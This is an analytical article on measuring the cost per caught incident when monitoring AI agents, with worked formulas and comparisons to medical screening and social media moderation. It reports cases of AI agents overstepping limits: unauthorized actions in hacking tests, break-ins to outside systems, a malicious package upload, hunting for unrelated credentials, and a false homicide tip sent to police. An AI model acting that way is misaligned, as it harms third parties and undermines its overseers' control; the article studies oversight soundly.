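# Cost per caught incident: comparing what AI oversight costs by human review, weaker models and frontier models

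## What cost per caught incident means

Cost per caught incident is what an organization spends on monitoring its AI agents over a period such as a month, divided by the number of confirmed harmful actions the monitoring finds in that period. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Nearly all of these actions are harmless, but occasionally an agent deletes records it had no permission to touch or sends private data to an outside address. Organizations pay for human reviewers or other AI models to catch these harmful actions.

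Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month and the company has to choose who or what checks them. Under human review, employees or contractors read what the agents did. The company can instead use a trusted weaker model, an AI model less capable than the agents that is cheap to run or that the company thinks is unlikely to deceive it. Or it can use a frontier monitor, one of the most capable models available, which should catch more but costs more per action and may be a copy of the model it is monitoring.

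Companies combine these approaches in practice. An OpenAI commenter in the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* said the company monitors its own coding agents mainly with its most powerful models and also runs older models over every trajectory (the record of an agent's work on one task). The commenter agreed that monitor and agent might collude but thought the strongest models were the better choice on balance, partly because the misbehavior OpenAI sees is mostly an obsession with completing the task.

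A company that uses an AI monitor still has to pay human reviewers. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, describes the arrangement at frontier AI companies, where models read transcripts of finished work and flag what looks suspicious, and people then read the flagged transcripts and judge whether anything bad happened.

### Incidents, alerts and error rates

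An incident is an agent action, or a linked series of actions, that meets a written definition of harm or unauthorized conduct. Each organization has to write its own definition. A monitor is the person or model that examines the actions. A monitor raises an alert when it decides that something may be wrong, and triage is the work of finding out whether the alert is right. A caught incident, or catch, is an incident that a monitor flagged and triage confirmed.

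The incident rate is the share of examined actions that are incidents. Recall is the share of incidents that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are incidents.

A monitor's precision depends on how rare incidents are as well as on how good the monitor is. If there are 10,000 harmless actions for every incident, a monitor that flags only 1 in 100 harmless actions still raises a hundred false alerts per incident, so it is an expensive mistake, and an easy one, to confuse the false positive rate with precision.

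### The formula

Let *N* be the number of actions in a period, *p* the incident rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The *N* actions include *Np* incidents, and the monitor flags *Npr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) actions are harmless, and the monitor flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. That makes *N*[*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*] alerts in all, and so

precision = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

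Now the money. *F* is the fixed cost for the period: the engineers who maintain the monitor, the logging system, the licenses. Examining one action costs *c*, and triaging one alert costs *t*. The whole bill is

*F* + *Nc* + *tN*[*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Assume for the moment that triage always reaches the right answer, so that every real incident the monitor flags becomes a catch. There are then *Npr* catches, and dividing the bill by that number gives

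cost per catch = *F*/(*Npr*) + *c*/(*pr*) + *t*/precision

The fixed-cost term, *F*/(*Npr*), spreads the overhead across the catches, so it halves if the number of actions doubles and *F* stays the same. The examination term, *c*/(*pr*), is the cost of examining actions. The monitor examines 1/(*pr*) actions per catch, which is about 11,100 when 1 action in 10,000 is an incident and recall is 90%. The triage term, *t*/precision, is the cost of sorting real alerts from false ones, since there are 1/precision alerts per catch.

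In human review, most of the cost comes from examining actions. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends a minute on each action (both figures are invented), *c* is $1. At the incident rate and recall just given, examination alone costs $11,111 per caught incident. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of misbehaving agents, reports a price of $0.0003 per agent step for a small model's judgment. At the same incident rate and recall, that comes to $3.33 per caught incident.

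When examination is that cheap, most of the variable cost can easily come from people handling alerts. Computer security teams already have this problem. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) ran eight detection pipelines over security logs and found that computing cost less than $0.0003 per million events for every detector. Yet the signature rules, which match known attack patterns, raised 4,600 false positives a day even with the smallest fleet in the test. According to the paper, the constraint is analysts' attention rather than compute.

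The assumption that triage is always right simplifies the formula, but it is false. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 actions by AI agents, and their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If triage identifies only a share *q* of the real incidents that reach it, the number of catches drops to *Nprq*, which divides every term of the formula by *q*. At *q* = 0.8, a catch costs 25% more. If triage also confirms incidents that never happened, the cost per catch looks lower than it is.

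### Why rare incidents make catches expensive

Every number in this example is invented. A company's agents take a million actions a month. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which most people would call accurate. Fixed costs are $20,000 a month, examining an action costs $0.002 and triaging an alert costs $10. Only the incident rate differs between the columns.

| | 1 incident in 100 actions | 1 incident in 10,000 actions |
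|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10,000 | 100 |
| Caught incidents | 9,000 | 90 |
| False alerts | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 0.9% |
| Monthly bill | $211,000 | $122,890 |
| Fixed cost per catch | $2.22 | $222.22 |
| Examination per catch | $0.22 | $22.22 |
| Triage per catch | $21.00 | $1,121.00 |
| **Cost per catch** | **$23.44** | **$1,365.44** |

The number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all the actions are harmless in both columns, but the number of catches falls a hundredfold. Triage staff who used to find a real incident in about every second alert now find one in every 112. The monthly bill falls because there are fewer alerts to work through, while the cost per catch rises 58-fold. A company whose agents become safer will therefore see its cost per catch rise, and a manager would be wrong to read that rise as waste, because it comes from having fewer incidents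 to catch.

When incidents are this rare, better recall barely lowers the cost per catch. A monitor that caught all 100 incidents, with everything else unchanged, would lower it only to about $1,230. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about $366.

This makes some research results hard to apply to a real company. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by their recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%. If 10% of the company's million monthly actions were falsely flagged, it would get about 100,000 false alerts a month and spend more than $11,000 on triage per catch. The comparison is loose because the paper measures whole transcripts, not single actions. The paper notes that misuse is rare in the world and common in benchmarks, and it avoids the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because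 that score changes with the share of harmful transcripts in the test. Precision measured on a benchmark with a large share of attacks has the same problem.

A rate of 1 in 10,000 is probably still high enough to worry about. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran its internal monitor over tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months, and about 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, or at most one per 10,000 trajectories. A trajectory usually contains many actions, so the rate per action is lower still. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor detected.

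### Origin in medical screening

Medical screening, like AI oversight, has to find rare cases with imperfect tests. *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease* (Wilson and Jungner, 1968), a book for the World Health Organization, adopts a 1951 definition of screening as "the presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" by tests that staff can apply quickly. A screening test does not give a diagnosis. People who test positive go on to a physician, much as an alert goes on to triage, and the economic purpose is to save the time of highly trained people. Wilson and Jungner doubted that routine chest X-rays for everyone still made economic sense once mass X-rays had dealt with the backlog of undetected tuberculosis and left fewer cases to find.

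Health economists call the measure cost per case detected. *Screening for neurocysticercosis in internationally adopted children*, a study of a tapeworm infection of the brain, defines it as the total cost of the tests in the screening protocol divided by the number of cases identified. The total includes the brain scan and clinical evaluation of every child with a positive blood test, so the cost per case includes following up false alarms.

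Whynes (2008), in *Could CT screening for lung cancer ever be cost effective*, built a model with nearly the same structure as the formula above, including the assumption that follow-up always yields the correct diagnosis. In the model, a CT scan costs £60, including £4 for administration, and investigating a positive result costs £503. One person in a hundred in the target group has lung cancer. The scan has 85% recall (which doctors call sensitivity) and a 15% false positive rate, so scanning 10,000 people would find 85 cancers and raise 1,485 false alarms. Dividing the cost of scans and investigations by the 85 cancers gives about £16,350 per cancer found. Investigation accounts for £9,290 of that and scanning for £7,060, even though the test is fairly accurate and as many as 1 in 100 of the people scanned have cancer.

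Funders have used the measure to decide what to fund. TB REACH, which pays for tuberculosis detection, at first recommended spending no more than $350 per additional case detected, according to *Determining the value of TB active case finding* (Sohn and colleagues, 2021). *Cost-per-diagnosis as a metric for monitoring cost-effectiveness of HIV testing programmes* (Phillips, Cambiano and colleagues, 2019) argues for the measure on practical grounds, since a testing program can measure its own cost per diagnosis but can't readily measure the cost of the ill health it prevents. In the paper's simulations of southern Africa, extra HIV testing was worth the money as long as a diagnosis cost less than $315.

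That threshold differed greatly by sex. Extra testing was worthwhile up to $585 per diagnosis for men, but for women it did not appear worthwhile even below $50. The price per catch does not measure what the catch is worth, and the same must be true for agents, since stopping the theft of a customer database justifies a higher price than stopping a misfiled support ticket.

Prices measured in one place are also a poor guide to prices elsewhere. *Economic evaluations of screening and case-finding for Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease (COPD)*, a systematic review, includes one study in which a correct diagnosis of this lung disease cost about $50 in Nepal and over $1,500 in Peru.

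The best-known objection to the measure is that it ignores false positives and missed cases. Swancutt, Hobbs and colleagues (2004) raised it in *A randomised controlled trial and cost effectiveness study of systematic screening*, their plan for a trial of screening for an irregular heartbeat in people over 65. They argued that average cost per case detected could therefore justify testing a few high-risk patients and ignoring everyone else. The formula does count false alerts, through the triage term, but it assigns no cost to missed incidents.

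*Cost-effectiveness of targeted screening for active pulmonary tuberculosis among asylum-seekers* compared screening all asylum-seekers in one German state with screening only higher-risk groups. Targeted screening lowered the cost per case detected from €41,700 to €21,700, but it also lowered the number of cases found from 73 to 58.

An AI monitor can look cheap in the same way. At 1 incident in 10,000, the company in the example could replace its monitor with a keyword filter that costs $1,000 a month to maintain and almost nothing to run. If the filter caught 10 of the 100 incidents and raised 10 false alerts, its cost per catch would be $120 rather than the monitor's $1,365, but it would miss 90 incidents rather than 10. Anyone who quotes a cost per catch should therefore include the recall. Swancutt and colleagues went further and compared screening methods by marginal cost, the extra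 cost of each extra case.

### Published figures for AI oversight

No company or research group appears to have published a measured cost per caught incident for AI agents. The closest figure is a rough estimate on the forum LessWrong. *A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org* suggests paying people to read transcripts from AI training runs and tests. It assumes ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) a month, a monitor that flags one in a thousand, and about 1,000 readers using software that makes their reading ten times faster. It estimates a cost of $5 million a month and, pessimistically, a yield of about 15 serious incidents, or roughly $333,000 per incident.

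Nobody has tried it, and both the cost and the yield are guesses. One commenter shared a check by the AI model Claude Opus 5 that put the true cost at least six times higher, or about $2 million per incident assuming the same yield. According to that check, the cost could be thousands of times higher, depending on the share of incidents one wants to catch.

Researchers publish the figures needed to calculate cost per caught incident, but usually for some other purpose. *Control Tax*, by Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, studies the trade-off between cost and effectiveness for trusted monitors. The talk *Hierarchical Monitoring* fixes a budget in dollars per harmless output and looks for the monitors that catch the largest share of harmful outputs within it. This approach suits a company with a set budget and avoids rewarding a monitor for catching only the easy cases. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which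 tests models that check whether security-testing agents stay within their permitted targets, reports precision, recall and cost separately because the two kinds of error have different consequences: a miss means the agent carries out a forbidden action, while false alarms take up people's time and, if frequent enough, teach them to approve without looking.

*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) comes closest in form to a cost per caught incident. Its formula for expected oversight cost assigns one price to each decision an agent makes alone and a higher price to each decision it passes to a human. But the result is a cost per case handled, which a company would pay even if it caught no incidents.

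An outsider would need the incident rate and the recall of a monitoring system in real use to turn such figures into a cost per catch. GovAI knows of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that have published anything about how they monitor their internal agents after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain harmful actions, but not how many of those transcripts get past the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence of high recall if employees notice only the obvious cases.

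## Deciding what counts as an incident, a catch and a cost

The same events can produce very different incident counts. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that models had acted against real people and organizations during its hacking tests. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* gives the total as 19 unauthorized actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts runs, and reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43. Its title calls the whole affair one incident. If reviewing Mythos 5's 43 runs had cost $17,000 (an invented figure), the cost per catch would have been $1,000 counting actions, about $1,900 counting runs, or $17,000 counting the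 whole affair as one incident.

None of these counts is wrong, so a company should write down its counting rules before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick the rules that give the cost per caught incident it wants.

### The unit examined

A monitor can examine single actions, whole sessions or whole tasks. Examining single actions suits a monitor that has to block a command before it runs, but someone still has to decide what counts as one action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI classifier that approves or blocks commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. The classifier treats several commands joined on one line as a single action. It doesn't check file searches or edits inside the project folder, because Claude Code allows those automatically.

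That second rule changes the incident rate. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are incidents and 600,000 are harmless reads and edits that skip the classifier. The incident rate is 1 in 10,000 if the company counts every action and 1 in 4,000 if it counts only those the classifier examined. Either rate works if the false positive rate uses the same denominator.

Sessions are a good unit for review after the fact because some incidents are visible only across a series of actions. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching through settings files for other credentials it could use. A reviewer who saw only one of those searches might well approve it. However, when sessions are the unit, three separate incidents in one session count as one. A task may run over many sessions and several agents. Counting by task is useful to a manager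 who wants to know how much oversight adds to the price of finished work, but it is usually too coarse for judging a monitor.

The choice of records to search matters at least as much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth case, the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which brought the rate to one per 120 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because most of the added transcripts had little chance of containing a break-in.

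### Severity classes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is easy to undo, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second scale records how explicitly the user asked for the action. Other companies should copy this second scale, because an agent that deletes a database on its user's clear orders has done something harmful without misbehaving.

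Grading is harder when an action could have done harm but didn't. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a set of unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. One model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a university's server, and another got around a fee for a state agency's data. In another case, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model reached a page about an unsolved murder, wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, and submitted this to the police.

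Whether the false tip counts as an incident depends on the definition. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, so a definition that requires a broken instruction would probably exclude the tip. A definition that requires actual harm might exclude it too, because police found the tip in the website's records marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police took the matter more seriously, and with reason, since it was luck that a spam filter stopped a false murder tip. Severity should therefore be graded by the harm an action could plausibly have done, with the actual harm recorded alongside,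 so that the grade doesn't depend on luck.

A company's incident count also depends on the lowest severity it includes. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic first searched for cases as severe as its earlier break-ins and found none. It then searched for less severe cases and found the website cases.

### Merging duplicates

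The number of incidents depends on what is counted, because one event can set off dozens of alerts and one cause can produce many events. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, and Anthropic counts this as one incident. The same article reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which is one incident if Anthropic counts uploads but could be many if it counts every machine that installs the package. If incidents are counted by root cause, all four break-ins by Anthropic's models might be a single incident, because they happened in tests that one outside partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet.

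When calculating the cost per catch, it is probably most useful to merge alerts that share both a victim and a cause. Merging by cause alone would hide how far the damage spread, and counting every run separately would reward a company for letting the same failure recur. The company should also record how many alerts it merged, since it paid someone to look at each one.

### Who confirms a catch

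A monitor should not confirm its own alerts. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic's announcement presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but a block is only an alert, and someone has to review a sample of the blocked commands to estimate how many were dangerous.

Blocking an action makes it harder to judge whether the catch was real, because nobody sees what the action would have done. Some cases are still easy, such as when a classifier inside Anthropic stopped an agent from deleting hundreds of GPUs' worth of running training jobs. Others depend on what the user wanted. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting shared copies of the code as well as local ones, only the user can say whether that was the request, so the user is the right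 person to confirm the catch.

Outsiders can confirm a few incidents, as the Philadelphia police did when they found the tip in their records. For most, the company is the only judge, and it has reasons to report few incidents, so that its agents look safe, and many catches, so that its monitoring looks efficient. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October findings are all self-reported and that the report gives no number of incidents, transcripts or runs. A cheap safeguard is to have a second person judge a sample of alerts without knowing which monitor raised them.

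If a company learns of an incident from a complaint, the incident counts as a miss for its monitor, even if staff later find the matching transcript.

### How late a catch may come

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip on July 18, 2026. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7 or 8, depending on the account. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

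Whether these count as catches depends entirely on the deadline. The table assumes that one review found both and cost $300,000. The dates come from Anthropic's disclosures, but the cost is invented.

| A detection counts if it comes | False tip (72 days) | January break-in (about 7 months) | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action takes effect | Missed | Missed | Undefined |
| Within 30 days | Missed | Missed | Undefined |
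| Within 90 days | Caught | Missed | $300,000 |
| At any time | Caught | Caught | $150,000 |

With a 75-day limit, the tip would count as a catch if the clock stops when the company finds the incident, and as a miss if it stops when the company tells the victim. The delay also complicates monthly reporting, because a report on July's monitoring written in August would have left out the tip, which nobody knew about yet. Crediting the catch to September would hide the July incident and make September's monitoring look more productive. Crediting it to July is more accurate but means revising old figures, which companies should expect to do.

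No single detection deadline fits every incident. Once an agent has sent private data to a stranger, finding out the next day is not much better than finding out the next month, whereas a bad change to a rarely used file does little damage until someone opens it. Late detection still helps, because the company can tell the victim and fix the cause. The simplest way to report this accurately is to count blocked actions separately from incidents found afterwards, and to give the typical delay for the second group.

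### The cost ledger

A useful test for whether to count an expense as a monitoring cost is whether the organization would stop paying it if it stopped monitoring. This test includes the extra storage that monitoring requires but excludes a logging system that engineers need anyway. The last column below is a generalization that won't fit every company.

| Cost | What it includes | Who usually bears it |
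|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running the monitor, storing transcripts, rescanning old ones | Whoever pays for the model |
| Triage labor | Reading alerts, questioning users, confirming catches | Security or safety staff |
| Engineering | Building the monitor, updating it, connecting agents to it | Engineering teams |
| Testing | Staged attacks, labeled examples, outside evaluators | The monitor's developer |
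| Wrongly blocked work | Retries, abandoned tasks, interrupted users | Teams that use the agents |
| Delay | Waiting for approval, postponed projects | Those teams and their customers |

Testing costs are easy to forget because much of the testing happens before the monitor goes into use. To test auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and had Apollo Research, an AI safety startup, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work for two weeks. A company that buys a finished monitor pays for such work through the price, but one that builds its own should spread the cost over the monitor's useful life. Otherwise, the first month's catches will look misleadingly expensive.

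The cost of wrongly blocking an action depends on what happens after the block. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in Anthropic's test, which would be 4,000 false blocks in a million actions. Usually the agent just tries another way. If a retry costs five cents (an assumption), the false blocks would waste $200. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a different classifier, which looks for agents trying to break out of test environments. When it flags an action, it ends the whole task and alerts a human. At the same false positive rate and an assumed $5 per lost task, the waste would be $20,000, plus the cost of the human's time.

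Delay can be the largest cost of oversight and the hardest to put a dollar figure on. A slow monitor holds up every action, including the harmless ones. A fast one can save money compared with what it replaces. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more code changes. People who chose to adopt it may already have been more productive, so a careful analyst would not credit the monitor with the full gain.

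The cost of responding to an incident should not count toward the cost of monitoring. After the break-ins, Anthropic paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October it also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These decisions were expensive, and counting them as monitoring costs would make a monitor that found serious trouble look worse than one that found nothing. Money the company spends on better monitoring as a result should count, as an engineering cost.

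### Whoever pays shapes the figure

Until August 7, 2026, Claude Code users paid for the extra tokens that the auto mode classifier used. Anthropic then stopped charging for these tokens on four subscription plans. Enterprise customers and those who bought access through cloud providers kept paying, though Anthropic planned to drop the charge for them too.

Suppose a subscribing team paid $300 a month for the classifier's tokens and lost $700 a month to wrongly blocked work, and the classifier caught five incidents a month (all invented figures). The team's cost per catch was $200. After the change, it no longer paid for the tokens, so its cost per catch fell to $140, although the monitoring had not improved. An enterprise customer with identical agents would still have reported $200. Anthropic now covers the other $60 per catch and has to recover it somewhere, perhaps through subscription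 prices.

A company can shrink its security budget without reducing the labor that oversight takes. If it dismisses its reviewers and asks employees to approve their own agents' actions, triage disappears from the security budget, but employees in every other department spend the same hours on it, unrecorded. A figure for comparing oversight regimes should therefore include the costs to everyone involved, while a figure for one buyer's decision can leave out what others pay, as long as the buyer is named.

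### Prevention and deterrence

Even with good rules, a lower cost per catch can mean worse oversight. For example, cutting off internet access stops test agents from sending false tips. The monitors then have fewer incidents to find but cost roughly the same to run, so each catch costs more.

If prevention stops every incident, the cost per caught incident is undefined because there are no catches to divide by. When Anthropic ran monitors over recent tests inside its own sandbox (a walled-off computing environment), it found no case of a model escaping to reach outside systems. The search produced useful information, but no cost per caught escape. Anthropic can still report what it spent, how many transcripts it searched and how many planted incidents the monitors found. Planted incidents are harmless imitations that testers insert to check whether monitors notice them. Without them, it is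 hard to tell whether zero catches means that no incidents occurred or that the monitors missed them all.

Economists have met this problem in policing. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) models offenders as people who weigh what they stand to gain against the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment. In Becker's model, policy should minimize the sum of the damage done by crime, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them, so convictions are not a goal in themselves. A police force that deters most burglars will make few arrests, so its cost per arrest will be high even though the force may be well worth funding.

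The cost per catch can rise when monitoring deters incidents, even as total costs fall. Suppose monitoring costs $50,000 a month and catches 50 of 60 incidents, each of which does $2,000 of damage whether or not anyone catches it. If people then learn about the monitoring and incidents fall to 12, of which 10 are caught, the cost per catch rises from $1,000 to $5,000, but the combined monthly cost of damage and monitoring falls from $170,000 to $74,000.

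Becker's account of deterrence assumes that offenders weigh the chance of getting caught. An employee who uses an agent to steal data can do this, and an agent that schemes against its operator might too. But most of the misbehavior in Anthropic's log comes from overeager agents that use a credential they happened to find or delete something that seemed to be in the way. These agents mostly don't consider whether they'll be caught, so training and blocking probably matter more for them than the threat of detection.

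The first catch of a new kind of failure can also be worth far more than its price suggests, because a fix can prevent repeats. If Anthropic had caught the January break-in when it happened, it might have found the faulty connection and prevented the three later break-ins. A first catch should get extra credit for the repeats that a fix prevents, but that credit is hard to estimate. Anthropic says that in tests its new tooling blocked all the website cases the company had described, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

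### Severity weights and harm averted

The easiest way to lower the cost per catch is to catch more of the minor incidents. In an invented example, two oversight regimes watch the same agents for a month, during which 180 minor incidents and 20 serious ones occur.

| | Broad monitor | Focused monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Minor incidents caught | 118 | 25 |
| Serious incidents caught | 2 | 15 |
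| **Cost per catch** | **$500** | **$2,000** |
| Weighted catches (minor = 1, serious = 50) | 218 | 775 |
| **Cost per weighted catch** | **$275** | **$103** |
| Recall, all incidents | 60% | 20% |
| Recall, serious incidents | 10% | 75% |

If every incident counts equally, the broad monitor costs a quarter as much per caught incident as the focused one. If a serious incident counts as much as 50 minor ones, the focused monitor costs less than half as much as the broad one. Overall recall doesn't show this reversal because it also favors the broad monitor, so a report has to give recall separately for each severity class.

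The weight of 50 is arbitrary, and a company that dislikes the result could choose another. A better approach is to find the weight at which the ranking changes. In this example, the regimes cost the same per weighted catch when a serious incident counts as about 10.7 minor ones. The focused monitor is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks leaking customer records is more than 11 times as bad as overwriting a scratch file, and they don't need to agree on the exact weight.

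A weighted count still includes in full any catch made after the damage is done. Cost per unit of harm averted corrects this by counting only the harm that a catch prevents. If five of the focused monitor's 15 serious catches came too late to help, they would count for nothing, and its cost would rise to $152 per weighted unit. But somebody has to estimate what would have happened without each catch. The false tip would apparently have led to nothing, since it had been sitting in a spam folder for 72 days.

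Health economists have argued over the same trade-off for decades. Cost per case detected counts a cancer found in time to cure the same as one found too late. Many therefore prefer cost per quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life gained between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). This lets a health service compare a cancer scan with a hip operation, but it requires assumptions about how long patients would have lived and how good their lives would have been. Critics also object that the weights undervalue extra years for people with disabilities.

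As a compromise, a company could set price ceilings for catching its agents' incidents, much as Phillips and colleagues calculated one for HIV diagnoses. It could estimate, perhaps once a year, how much harm a typical catch averts in each severity class, set a maximum price per catch for each class, and check the monthly figures against those limits.

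## What platforms pay for content moderation

Social media companies ran large oversight systems long before AI agents needed monitoring. In content moderation, software and human reviewers check users' posts against the company's rules and remove those that break them, so a correctly removed post is roughly equivalent to a caught incident. TikTok has disclosed its moderation spending and the number of videos it removes, which is enough for a first estimate of the cost per caught incident.

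### TikTok's spending per removed video

TikTok's head of operations told reporters in July 2025 that the company spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety, the industry's name for moderation and related work (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025). The same article, *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures*, reports that TikTok removed more than 500 million videos in 2024, which puts the cost at no more than about $4 per removed video. The spending figure applies to 2024 too, since TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) quotes a spokesperson who expected to spend $2 billion that year. The maximum cost per video could be slightly higher, because Asia Business Daily's *Global Head of Trust and Safety Briefing* gives annual spending as "more than" $2 billion.

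It is also a crude ceiling, because the budget covers much besides video removals. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing to the state's attorney general, describes the work. Software checks every video before it appears, removes those it rates as very likely to break the rules, and passes less certain cases to a person. Staff also review users' reports, videos that become popular, and appeals against removals. Other staff write detection rules, work with outside fact-checkers or design safety features. TikTok might well keep some of those features if it stopped moderating, in which case their cost is not a monitoring cost.

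Videos are also a small part of what TikTok removes. In the third quarter of 2024, according to TikTok (2024), it removed 147 million videos and 1.3 billion comments, closed 12 million livestreams and banned 214 million accounts. One quarter's share of the annual budget is $500 million. Dividing that by the number of videos gives $3.40 per video, while dividing it by the total number of actions gives 30 cents per action. The even split is surely wrong too, since judging a comment takes less work than judging a video, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the estimated cost depends on how one divides the budget.

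TikTok's removals have grown since 2024. The table combines figures from four of its quarterly reports, as published in Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, IT-Online, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

| Quarter | Videos removed | Share removed by automation | Videos reinstated |
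|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 204.5 million | 91.2% | 9.0 million |
| October–December 2025 | 175.3 million | 87.0% | 8.4 million |
| January–March 2026 | 184.0 million | 96.7% | 8.8 million |
| April–June 2026 | 188.3 million | 97.4% | 6.3 million |
| **Twelve months** | **752.1 million** | **93.1%** | **32.5 million** |

If TikTok still spends $2 billion a year, the maximum cost per removal has fallen to about $2.66. Excluding reinstated videos, which were presumably removed by mistake, raises it to $2.78.

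TikTok (2026) reports that it restored under 5% of removed videos in the last quarter of 2025, and offers this as evidence of its accuracy. That share is closer to a minimum for the error rate, because not everyone appeals and so some mistakes never get corrected.

The cost of individual removals also varies widely around the average. TikTok's software detects near-copies of videos that broke the rules before, and removing each additional copy costs almost nothing. Doubtful cases that reach a person cost far more. There are fewer of those now, as removals that didn't come from automation fell from about 23 million in the last quarter of 2025 to 5 million in the second quarter of 2026.

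### Accuracy and automation at Meta

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a better measure of accuracy, "enforcement precision", which is the share of removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. If TikTok's precision were 87% to 90%, its $2.66 per removal would become roughly $3 per correct removal. Errors on this scale affect the estimate much less than the choice of how much of the budget to charge to videos.

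Precision that high is impressive when violations are rare. Meta removed less than 1% of what people posted that quarter, so to be right about nine times in ten, it had to keep mistaken removals below 0.1% of all posts.

Even so, a tiny error rate produces many mistakes on a platform of this size. Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million wrong removals. Most of the harm falls on the users who lose their posts, and moderation budgets don't include it. Automation can also make many mistakes at once. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

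Meta is now moving much of its human review to large language models. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch only where the AI has consistently outperformed existing methods in every test. People still make the final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

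By June, language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarized in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta aimed to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, which they saw as a way to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that money was the reason and cited quality, saying that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

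These gains are useful but too small to make moderation much cheaper by themselves. Finding 10% more violations for the same money would cut the cost per catch by about 9%. If 10 of every 100 removals are wrong, making 13% fewer mistakes would raise precision from 90% to about 91%. Savings in the billions would have to come almost entirely from cheaper reviews, and Meta has not said what a model's decision costs compared with a person's.

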